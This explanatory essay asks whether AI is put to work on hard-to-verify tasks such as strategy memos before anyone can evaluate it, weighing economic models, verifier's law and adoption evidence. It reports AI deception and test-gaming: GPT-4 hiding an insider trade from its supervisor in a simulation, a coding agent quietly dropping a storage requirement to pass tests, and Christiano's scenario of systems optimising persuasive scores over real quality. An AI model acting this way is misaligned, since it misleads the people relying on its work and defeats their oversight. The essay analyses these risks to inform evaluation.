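# Does AI automation reach hard-to-verify tasks before anyone can evaluate its performance on them?

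## What makes a task hard to verify

A task is hard to verify when nobody can reliably judge its result at a cost and speed the user can accept. Business strategy, much professional judgment and open-ended research are the usual examples. AI researchers contrast such work with programming and mathematics, where machines can do much of the checking by running tests on code or using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. AI has advanced fastest where checks like these exist. But organizations also give AI systems work that can't be checked against known answers, and people disagree about whether they do so before anyone knows how well the systems perform.

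Suppose a maker of water filters asks an AI system whether it should start selling in Brazil. An hour later, the directors have a well-written twelve-page memo. It estimates the market at $400 million a year, lists five local competitors, gives the import duty, forecasts that the business will break even in its third year, and recommends going ahead. How could the directors find out whether this is good advice, and when?

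Anyone can check parts of the answer the same afternoon by looking up the import duty and confirming that the five competitors exist. Checking the market figure would take an analyst perhaps a week and some purchased sales data. Nobody can check the break-even forecast until the third year's accounts close. The company may never find out whether entering Brazil, as the answer recommends, is better than staying at home or trying Mexico, because it will do only one of these things.

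The effort needed to check a claim therefore varies a great deal within a single document. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests how language models respond when users push an answer on them, treats the difficulty of checking as a property of the claim, not of the task. In its example, a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, a user insists that the Dane owns the dog. One clue may be enough to contradict this, or the solver may have to combine several. The paper measures difficulty by the smallest number of clues that together contradict the claim, and two claims about the same puzzle can differ widely on that measure. The claims in a market-entry memo also vary in how hard they are to check, although nobody can count clues there, and the easy ones are mostly not the ones the decision depends on. For example, a memo can have every duty and company name right and still be badly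 wrong about demand.

### Terms

Ground truth is the fact against which people finally judge a result. For the break-even forecast, it is the third-year accounts. Some AI papers use the phrase more narrowly, for a single fixed answer. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI systems that grade other AI systems, classifies a web-search task as having "no ground truth" if it asks for, say, any three items that fit a description. Many responses to such a task could be right, but that alone does not make it hard to verify, because a person can still check the items one by one. The benchmark's annotators did roughly this when they wrote criteria for each response and marked it on every criterion.

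Feedback delay is the time between a decision and when someone can know its quality, which is about three years for the forecast. While they wait, people rely on a proxy metric, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The directors might ask how many of the memo's citations hold up, or whether an experienced consultant finds it convincing. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the trade-off between measuring an outcome directly and using a proxy. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it would affect patients. The note's business example is a document on company culture, which is hard to grade by reading it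 but might affect profit later. A market-entry memo might also affect profit, although profit has many other causes.

An evaluation is a planned measurement of how well a system does a task, compared with people or another system, so a close reading of one memo doesn't count. An evaluation might take fifty past market entries, give the AI and a group of consultants the facts available at the time of each, and compare both sets of recommendations with what happened. Deployment means using a system for real work, where its output has consequences, rather than in a trial.

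AI can be deployed as assistance, where a person still makes the decision, or through delegation, where the system's output stands without a person judging it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a shift from assistance toward delegation in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Early on, AI agents run experiments while humans set the direction and judge the evidence as a whole. Later, the agents propose research directions and increasingly write the overall safety assessments, while humans act much like a funding body reading the results of a grant.

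The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even at the early stage, agents make many small judgment calls, such as which behaviors to look for and how to present their findings, and that these affect the larger judgments humans think they have kept for themselves. If the AI that wrote the Brazil memo left out a sixth competitor, it influenced the decision even if a human signed it.

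### The obstacles to checking

"Hard to verify" covers several different obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Delay is in some ways the mildest obstacle to verification, because the outcome eventually arrives. The break-even forecast can be checked against what happens. An idea for improving an AI model is hard to grade on paper, but its effect, if any, eventually shows in the model's performance. An evaluator who does not want to wait can use past cases with known outcomes, as in the trial with fifty past market entries, provided the AI has not already learned those outcomes from its training data.

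Some tasks are also hard to verify because checking takes too much work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls verification expensive when it takes nearly as much work as doing the task. To be sure of a translation, for example, someone more or less has to translate the passage again. Similarly, if an AI extracts a number from an irregular table in each of a million PDFs, a person checking any one answer must open the file, find the table and read the number. The right answers are clear, but nobody will check a million files. A person can still check a few hundred at random and get a decent estimate of the error rate. So a task can be quite easy to evaluate even when it is impractical to verify every result. This distinction matters for what people can know about the AI's performance before deployment.

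Sampling helps less when only scarce experts can do the checking, and even less when those experts are unreliable. *DeepFact* (2026) tested how reliably experts check research reports written by AI. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from such reports, and mixed in claims whose status the researchers already knew. They made some of these by planting errors in genuine sentences, for instance by crediting a finding to the wrong source or swapping cause and effect. They concluded that unaided expert checking was unreliable. This suggests that hiring better checkers may not solve the problem, even for factual questions with definite answers.

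On other questions, the experts do not share a standard. One director may want cash within three years and another a large market share within ten, and a memo that satisfies the first will look timid to the second. *benchmarking real work*, a forum post on how to test AI on realistic software jobs, distinguishes tasks that are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear from tasks where people know the goal but still cannot easily tell whether anyone has reached it. The directors' problem is of the first kind, and measurement cannot solve it because they have to decide on the goal themselves.

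Experts can agree that work is good and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, but people do it well. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have given high marks to work that wrongly assumed the aether existed.

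Luck makes advice hard to evaluate even when the outcome arrives promptly and everyone agrees on how to read it. A sound plan for entering Brazil can fail because the currency collapses, and a careless one can succeed because a rival goes bankrupt. If good advice leads to success 60 percent of the time and poor advice 45 percent, directors who start out thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance that their advice was good from 50 percent to only about 57 percent after one success. They would need to see the results of many such decisions to tell good advice from poor, and few firms enter enough countries for that.

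Verification is harder still when it depends on what would have happened under an option nobody took. If the company goes into Brazil and loses money, it learns something about Brazil but not what would have happened in Mexico. Doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have woken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological predictions where the outcome that matters may never be observed. It asks experts what they think would have happened and turns their answers into probabilities, but warns against treating those answers as ground truth. Experts may disagree without any of them having made a mistake, because there may be no way to know. The paper also cites Schoeffer and colleagues, who found that different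 reasonable ways of handling the uncertain patients produced materially different models, even though the models did about equally well on patients whose outcomes doctors had observed. This should worry evaluators in other fields, because the models' good scores on the checkable cases didn't show how well they handled the rest.

In a few fields, work is hard to verify because testing it directly is dangerous. Researchers cannot safely release a possibly hostile AI system into the world to see whether it does harm, or correct their mistakes by the usual trial and error, so they rely on proxies.

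### Messy tasks

A task can be messy, in that nobody can state a rule for success, and still be easy to verify. People often take success at one kind of task as evidence about the other because both feel vague. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, a short forum post, gives an example. Its author had found language models useful for comments on a complex philosophical essay and wondered whether this showed that they can handle hard-to-verify work. The tentative answer was no. Nobody could state a rule for what makes a writer think "yes, good suggestion", but it is easy to observe whether the writer had that reaction. It is much harder to find out whether the suggestion made the essay better at its purpose, which was to leave readers with more informed and sensible views. The writer's reaction presumably tracks actual improvement to some degree, but the advice would look just as impressive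 if the link were weak.

Similarly, a system can become good at writing memos that the water-filter company's directors admire without becoming good at choosing countries, and the directors' admiration would not reveal the gap. Messiness is a poor guide to how hard a task is to verify. Spotting a bus is messy but easy to check, and it takes three years to check a forecast of third-year profit even though the task is clearly defined.

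The label "hard to verify" is also not permanent. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models, released over three years, tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The oldest models failed so completely that even a careful grader would have found nothing to credit, and at that time the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks that people now call impossible to test may only be ones that AI does too badly for a test to be worth building.

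### What "before anyone can evaluate" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

A task may be hard to verify because no valid test of it exists. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) explains validity with a ten-word spelling test. The test is reliable because different markers will give a pupil the same score, but it is not a valid test of writing because the score is weak evidence of how well the pupil writes. A checklist for market-entry memos could fail in the same way if graders all agreed that a memo lists competitors but their agreement didn't show that the memo was good. Showing that a test is valid requires evidence that its scores correlate with the outcomes people care about.

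Benchmark builders screen out hard-to-verify tasks, so the lack of a benchmark is only weak evidence that no one can evaluate AI on a task. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends rejecting any task with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. It suggests that for a well-specified task, two experts could separately write checking programs that accept the same solutions. Hardly any strategy work would meet that standard. *benchmarking real work* argues that existing test sets therefore contain too few fuzzy tasks and may overstate what AI can do on long projects.

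Or a workable test might exist that nobody has run. The trial with fifty past market entries, for example, would be laborious, and the consultants would have to be paid, but it could in principle be done. Here we need a survey of the trials researchers have run and a rough estimate of what the missing ones would cost. As a rule of thumb for cost, *benchmarking real work* suggests keeping the total spent on grading a task, over the task's whole life, near the cost of having a person do it once for comparison. If each grading costs 5 percent of that, the budget covers about 20 gradings. The post proposes to make grading that cheap by asking engineers to judge an AI's attempt at work they have just finished themselves, but concedes that this mostly wouldn't work for strategy documents and exploratory research.

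Finally, someone may have run a good test that the adopter ignored or never heard of. Establishing this takes evidence from inside organizations about what buyers ask for, what they read before they sign, and whether a poor result ever stopped a purchase. Ignoring a test is sometimes reasonable, for example if it covered an older model or a different kind of decision.

A single sound trial of AI strategy advice would refute the claim that no valid test is possible, but not the claim that most adopters are guessing how well the advice works. The answer also depends on who counts as "anyone", since a developer may have results that its customers have never seen.

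### Three views

Some people think organizations deploy AI before anyone can evaluate it properly. They argue that AI is reducing the effort of producing work much faster than anyone is reducing the effort of checking it, so organizations come to rely on systems whose quality nobody has established. Others think the difficulty of checking work holds automation back. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it, and breaks verifiability into five properties, including how quickly work can be checked and whether people agree on what counts as good. A third view is that evaluation is already good enough, because judging work is generally easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this asymmetry holds for academic research, including alignment research.

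## The view that deployment outruns evaluation

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, business-school researchers Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most detailed case that organizations will use AI for work they cannot check. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They argue that the cost of doing work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it. Companies can buy more computing power to do the work, but they cannot quickly produce more of the experienced people who check it. The researchers expect many firms to use AI without checking its work.

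Catalini and colleagues think machines can take over any task whose results someone can measure, however much training it used to require. Economists have usually assumed instead that machines take over routine work and that education protects people whose work is not routine. If Catalini and colleagues are right, hard-to-verify work ought to be the safest kind, but they use their model to explain why it might not be.

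### The two costs

The model rests on two formulas:

Cost to automate = task entropy ÷ (compute × knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Entropy is the number of things someone would have to measure to do the task well. The paper's examples of high-entropy work are business strategy and engineering breakthroughs. Knowledge includes public science and a firm's private records.

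The formula for verification is less obvious, since reading a strategy memo takes an afternoon whether its results arrive in one year or in five. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period during which someone is responsible for an undiscovered mistake, so their cost to verify is closer to the price of a guarantee than to a reviewer's fee. A venture capitalist, for example, may review a young company in a day but stands behind the investment for a decade. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often sense how a plan will turn out before the results arrive.

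A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. A task counts as verifiable when verifying it costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to have it checked.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the wage is 100, the verification budget is 200 and the available experience is 5. A strategy memo has an entropy of 800 and a feedback delay of 50. Verifying it costs 100 × 50 ÷ 5, or 1,000, which is five times the budget. When compute × knowledge is 5, an AI memo costs 800 ÷ 5, or 160, so the firm saves money by paying a person 100 to write it. When compute × knowledge reaches 10, the AI memo costs 80, and the firm saves 20 by switching to AI. Verifying the memo still costs 1,000, because the verification cost does not depend on compute.

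The firm could bring the memo within its budget by finding someone with more than five times the experience, or by learning the outcome in less than a fifth of the time. But more experienced experts also charge more. If someone with an experience of 25 costs 600 instead of 100, the cost of verification rises to 1,200. The authors call this a "verification cost disease". *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. This is a stronger claim than the model supports, since better records and faster feedback can make checking cheaper in the model.

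### The four zones

The two thresholds divide all work into four zones. The table shows one task in each zone when compute × knowledge is 10. The figures are again invented.

| Task | Entropy | Feedback delay | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software bug | 400 | 1 | 40 | 20 | Safe Industrial: cheap to automate, affordable to verify |
| Writing a strategy memo | 800 | 50 | 80 | 1,000 | Runaway Risk: cheap to automate, unaffordable to verify |
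| Repairing an antique clock | 3,000 | 2 | 300 | 40 | Human Artisan: expensive to automate, affordable to verify |
| Choosing a startup to fund | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Pure Tacit: expensive to automate, unaffordable to verify |

If compute × knowledge rises from 10 to 60, the cost of automating the clock repair falls to 50 and that of choosing a startup to about 83, both below the wage. The clock repair then moves into the Safe Industrial zone and the choice of startup into Runaway Risk. As computing power grows, every task eventually becomes cheap to automate, but the verification column stays the same.

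Catalini and colleagues name corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital as fields too expensive to audit, and warn that such work is "dangerously easy to fake". An AI system can produce the persuasive writing and good quarterly figures that usually go with a sound strategy, even when the strategy has a flaw that stays hidden for years.

Perhaps 800 is the entropy of writing a strategy memo that looks good, and the entropy of working out which country to enter is 8,000. For 80, an AI could then write a memo that looks good long before it could work out which country to enter at a price worth paying. A firm that couldn't tell the difference would think the AI was offering to do the whole job for 80, and would see no reason to wait.

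The authors are inconsistent about whether slow feedback protects work from automation. They advise workers that the longer a task takes to show results, the longer it will resist automation, and give the example of an investor who backs very young companies. Yet their formula for the cost to automate does not include feedback delay. If slow feedback also made it harder to train an AI on strategy, and this doubled the cost of an AI memo from 80 to 160, the firm would keep its human strategist. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini listed frontier research and large organizational change among the fields that escape measurement, at least for now. Both claims can hold at different dates, with work staying in the Pure Tacit zone until enough compute moves it into Runaway Risk. But then the model does not establish that strategy is at risk today.

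### Why going ahead can pay

A firm may profit from unchecked AI work that does more harm than good. Suppose each AI memo saves the firm 20 but adds a 10 percent chance of a loss of 500. The expected loss is 50, which is more than the saving. But if the firm has to pay only a fifth of any loss, its own expected loss is 10, so on average it comes out 10 ahead while other people lose 40.

The firm's spending on checking therefore depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. Catalini and colleagues conclude that as this share approaches zero, the most profitable amount of checking falls to the minimum. They predict that firms will hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are expensive for whoever causes them, but not where harm is spread thinly across many people or the law is weak. Surveys of firms that adopt AI can test this prediction. Competition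 also discourages checking, because rivals can copy a good way to check AI output, which gives each firm a reason to let another pay to develop it. And if buyers cannot tell whether work has been checked, unchecked work drives out checked work because it is cheaper.

This explanation fits some tasks better than others. When a company sells software with a hidden security flaw, its customers may bear most of the loss. If the water-filter company enters the wrong country, most of the loss falls on its own shareholders and staff, so the directors have good reason to care whether the memo was right. The authors accept that sensible people will try to avoid this sort of mistake, but worry that people will be tempted to take early signs of success for actual success. A manager who ordered the memo might also have been promoted by the time the third-year accounts close, and so escape the loss that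 the company bears.

Employees sometimes use AI without anyone in charge having decided to deploy it. Catalini and colleagues cite the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who describes "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to get through much more work and hide it from their managers. An organization can't evaluate AI that it doesn't know its staff are using.

Adoption so far only partly supports the argument. The authors say the first AI products to spread widely were ones whose results people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This suggests that adoption is slower when results are hard to check. Catalini told Farsight that verification is the "final bottleneck" for many tasks and part of the reason today's models have not yet had their full effect. The authors claim that difficulty in checking holds back adoption less as AI agents take on longer work and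 competitors press ahead. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that companies often ship AI-written code faster than anyone can review it, but gives no figures for how often. Code is also relatively easy to check.

### The loss of apprentices

The model also has a part that plays out over years. People learn to judge work by doing it, mostly as juniors, so a firm that automates its junior work also stops training its future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their formula, experience grows with the time people spend on measurable work or in simulated practice, and fades at a constant rate. It settles at:

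Experience = (time on measurable work + time in practice) ÷ rate of loss

Suppose people spend half their time on measurable work and none on practice, and that experience fades by 10 percent a year. Experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, the figure in the earlier example. If AI then takes over half of that work, experience falls gradually toward 2.5. A task with a feedback delay of 8 cost 160 to verify at the start, within the firm's budget of 200. After about five years, experience has fallen to 4 and the cost has reached 200. Beyond that point the firm can no longer afford to check the work, even though neither the task nor the AI has changed. The cost eventually settles at 320.

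Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a town hall held by a California state senator, describes a four-step process in which firms automate entry-level work because it is cheap, juniors do not build judgment, the supply of experts thins, and nobody is left who can check the machines. There is evidence for the beginning of this sequence. Wu cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. But fewer junior jobs today do not show that checking has become worse. If Wu is right, that damage should take years to appear.

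They also cite Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainees who got less practice in the operating room turned to "shadow learning" to pick up the skills they needed. The study supports the claim that automation can remove the usual training, but it also suggests that some people will find another way to learn.

Experienced workers face a different problem, which the authors call the "codifier's curse". When a consultant corrects an AI system's market-entry memos, the corrections become data from which the next system can learn. This adds to the knowledge in the formula for automation and makes later memos cheaper to produce. The checking that keeps today's AI work sound therefore also extends the range of work that AI can take over. Consultants as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but any one who refuses loses the fee to somebody else.

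Catalini proposes simulated practice to make up for the shortage of training, with AI generating the cases that junior work used to supply. In the example, people would have to spend a quarter of their time in practice to keep experience at 5. The authors concede that simulation can teach people only what is already known, since a machine can do any task that someone can simulate perfectly. For market entry this limit comes early, because a simulator realistic enough to teach juniors which entries succeed would need to predict which entries succeed, and the directors could simply run the memo through it.

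### Problems with the model

Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Because the gap is a difference between two shares, it can be zero even when the danger is present. For example, in an economy with 10 tasks, AI might be able to do 6 cheaply and people might be able to afford to verify 6, with 4 tasks in both groups. The gap would be zero, even though AI could cheaply do 2 tasks whose results nobody could afford to check.

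The authors acknowledge this, noting that the gap can even be negative and that the risk comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They keep the gap as a rough gauge because it converges with the number of such tasks as computing power grows. If AI could do all 10 tasks cheaply and people could still verify only 6, both the gap and the number of unchecked tasks would be 4.

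Before that point is reached, the choice of measure makes a large difference. The authors use the gap to calculate how aligned AI systems will be in the long run:

Long-run alignment = oversight ÷ (oversight + drift rate × gap)

If oversight is 0.1 and the drift rate is 1, the formula gives the ten-task economy a long-run alignment of 1, or perfect, because the gap is zero. It does so even though a third of the work that AI can cheaply do in that economy goes unchecked. Replacing the gap with the share of unchecked tasks, 0.2, lowers long-run alignment to one third.

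The model also treats unverified work as worth nothing. Suppose AI systems produce 100 units of work and people can verify 60. The production formula includes only those 60. A separate formula for harm multiplies the other 40 by the degree of misalignment, so if alignment is 0.9, only 4 of them do damage. The remaining 36 are what people wanted, but the model doesn't count them as output. This undervalues unverified work, since an unchecked translation of a letter, for example, usually still lets someone read the letter.

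The authors defend this assumption by arguing that unchecked work can look fine until its hidden harm appears. Their examples include code that passes every test but contains a security hole, and a tutoring system that pleases students by giving them the answers. Such harm justifies valuing unchecked work below its face value, but not at zero. Valuing it at zero also conflicts with the authors' account of why firms deploy it. If it earned nothing, no firm would pay for the computing power to produce it, so somebody must be paying for it as though it were good. The authors acknowledge this when they describe "counterfeit utility", output that nobody can distinguish from the real thing at first, but their production formula leaves that income out.

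The core model assumes that the amount of AI labor in use grows in proportion to computing power, regardless of what people can verify, rather than deriving deployment from a firm's decision. A later part of the paper sketches how a profit-seeking firm would choose how much to deploy and check, but leaves the full treatment to a future version. So the authors partly assume their conclusion that deployment outruns checking.

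For the question of who can evaluate AI, the most important omission may be that the model has a separate verification cost for each task, although one evaluation can serve many tasks. If the trial with fifty past market entries cost 20,000 and the AI then wrote 1,000 memos, the trial would cost 20 per memo, a tenth of the verification budget in the example. Sharing evaluations in this way is compatible with the argument of Catalini and colleagues, who say that archives of past outcomes and registries of failures can shorten the effective feedback delay, and who want governments to pay for such records as a public good. But a firm bears the whole cost of a trial whose results would help everyone, so the trial may never happen even if its cost per memo would be low.

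The paper does not fit its model to data. Nobody has measured the entropy of a market-entry memo, or the stock of experience at a consulting firm, in units the formulas could use. The model therefore cannot estimate how much work is in the Runaway Risk zone now, or when strategy might enter it. The paper's forecast that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months does not come from the equations.

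The argument relies on historical cases rather than data, and the cases support it unevenly. Thalidomide fits well, since chemists could make the drug before biologists could establish its long-term effects. The flash crash of 2010, when automated trading left the US stock market with few buyers within minutes, fits less well because the failure was obvious almost immediately. Zillow Offers, an American home-buying business that closed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued houses, falls in between. Reselling a house shows whether the algorithm priced it correctly, often within months, but the company had bought many houses before it had enough sales to judge the algorithm. These cases show that organizations sometimes rely on systems they have not adequately checked, but they were chosen because they went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often that happens.

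Farsight suggested to Catalini that the argument reflects the habits of the technology industry and may not apply where results are harder to measure. Catalini replied that the effects appear first in software because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and that legal due diligence, financial modeling and medical triage are also exposed. But Catalini included those fields because people can track and grade their inputs and results, so the reply doesn't settle what happens with work that can't be checked.

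### Getting what you measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forum post *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a way AI could go wrong even if nobody skips a check. Its first part contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder ones they stand in for. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, but trial and error won't show them how to help Bob find out whether he should vote for her, because there is no quick result to learn from. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with helping them live well.

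People already find it easier to pursue what they can measure than what they can't. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever scores best. At first the score and the real goal improve together, since most of the easy ways to raise the score are honest. Later, raising the score no longer reliably advances the goal.

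An invented example shows how this could happen with the strategy memos. Suppose the directors score each memo by how convincing they find it, and the score is the sum of its soundness and its polish, which they cannot see separately. One memo has 6 for soundness and 2 for polish, a total of 8. Another has 4 and 5, a total of 9, so the directors prefer it. If a developer generates thousands of variants and keeps the highest scorers, and polish is easier to add than soundness, the memos will become more polished and their scores will keep rising, but the advice may get worse.

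In Catalini and colleagues' model, the danger comes from work that firms do not pay to check. Here the directors read and score every memo, but they are misled by relying on the scores. Spending more on the same kind of checking would make this worse by giving the developer more scores to optimize. Christiano's own business example is that investors will eventually have advisers who manipulate them into believing their money has changed the world.

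Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI system will pursue a measured goal at the expense of an unmeasured one. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 trade stocks in a simulation. The model made an illegal trade on inside information and hid the reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. The researchers built the situation and could see everything the model did, so the experiment shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is in real work. In settings closer to ordinary use, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has reported AI work that looks better than it is.

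Christiano's larger claim is a forecast and difficult to test. Christiano expects people to notice and repair bad measures for a while, until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Until then, the problems would look much like corporate lobbying or the old problem of getting managers to act in owners' interests. Police forces chased crime statistics long before machine learning, and societies survived it. The new problem would be a search for high scores that works faster than people can repair the measures, and its early signs would be hard to distinguish from these familiar problems.

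In the comments on the post, Christiano added that people will most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. The post describes what failure would probably look like if they did not. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow decline would last. Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo the damage done by systems that maximize clicks, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose almost all control. For the water-filter company, the disagreement is about whether its directors would get an AI honest enough to tell them that their well-written memos were bad before they stopped looking for one.

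## The view that hard checking holds automation back

Catalini and colleagues expect organizations to put AI to work without checking it, but other writers expect the lack of a check to delay automation. They argue that developers find it hard to train a system on work they cannot score, and that organizations are reluctant to hand over important work without proof that the system is reliable.

### Training on work that a program can check

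*How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a guide by the investment firm Wing VC, credits much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the correct attempts.

Suppose the problem is to write a function that finds the median of a list. The model writes eight attempts. A program runs each one on some test lists and gives it 1 if every result is correct and 0 otherwise. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above average and the other six are 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, the training program adjusts the model in proportion to these differences, making it more likely to write text like the passing attempts and less likely to write text like the failing ones. If all eight attempts pass,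 or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Someone writes tests for finding a median once, and a computer can then run them on any number of the model's attempts. Nobody has to show the model how to find a median, and the tests can check solutions that their author would never have thought of.

This is the basis of "verifier's law", which Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei says the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is, a loose use of the word because neither quantity has units. Wei also makes the bolder prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The table lists Wei's five properties of a verifiable task, with rough, illustrative scores for three kinds of work.

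| Property | Coding problem with tests | Legal memo on whether to sue | Choice of research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | High | High for citations, low for strategy | Low |
| Fast to verify: a check takes seconds | High | Low: hours for a lawyer, years for a verdict | Very low: often years |
| Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once | High | Low: needs many lawyers | Very low: each direction needs its own project |
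| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Fairly high | Low: good cases sometimes lose | Low: good ideas sometimes fail |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Medium | Medium | Low |

Even the coding problem is not perfectly easy to check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed the tests but was useless. Most coding tests also give only a pass or a fail, though Wei notes that developers can average many such results to get a finer score.

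The research direction does worst because it is much easier to propose than to check. Wei's example is a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to suggest and years to test. There is some sign of the same split within research. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design political science studies well but mostly fail to pick better questions.

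Wei thinks speed matters most, because a model learns more when it gets more feedback. A developer who runs a thousand five-second coding checks at a time can complete about 17 million a day. A lawyer who spends half an hour on each memo gets through 16 in a working day. A research group that follows one direction for two years gets one result, and may not know whether to credit the direction or the group.

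A fast check also helps after training. Wei points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that makes guesses, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, because a program can measure every candidate. No comparable program can score a thousand candidate countries for the water-filter company.

Wei's historical evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them were easy to verify. This record is good evidence that AI quickly learns to do tasks that are easy to check. It is much weaker evidence that hard-to-check tasks are harder for AI, because benchmark builders screen those tasks out.

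The law also doesn't imply that AI will be useless at legal memos. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that on tasks nobody can verify, a model must rely on skills that carry over from other tasks or on weaker methods such as imitation. A model that has read many thousands of memos can write a passable one. Developers can also train it toward the answers people prefer, but according to Wing VC's guide, this has not produced jumps in subjective work like those that checkable rewards produced in mathematics and code.

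Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a leading optimist about AI, has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The rest, "my one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", concerned tasks that aren't verifiable, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. For programming, he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years.

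Those three tasks are hard to check in different ways. A laboratory can test fairly quickly whether a molecule cuts DNA, but it is hard to know beforehand that the molecule is worth studying. A Mars mission gives a clear result, but only once and at enormous cost. Readers may never agree on how good a novel is.

### Proof before delegation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if AI methods improve quickly. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and organizations then have to change how they work to use it. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

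Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods, usually a simple regression. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to predict from testing how a complicated model will behave in use.

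Regulators, insurers and professionals can refuse to go ahead with automation that is hard to check. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, though The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An insurer that cannot estimate how often a system fails will struggle to price cover for its mistakes. A lawyer who signs a court filing has to answer for it, even if another person or an AI system wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the restraint, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

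The "capability-reliability gap" is the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. AlphaZero, an AI system for board games, learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes two sources of delay: developers must wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix the system's bugs.

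Average scores can hide whether a system's failures are predictable. Suppose two systems each review 100 contracts and get 90 right. One always fails on contracts under foreign law, so a firm can send those to a lawyer and delegate the rest. The other fails unpredictably, so a lawyer still has to read all 100. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

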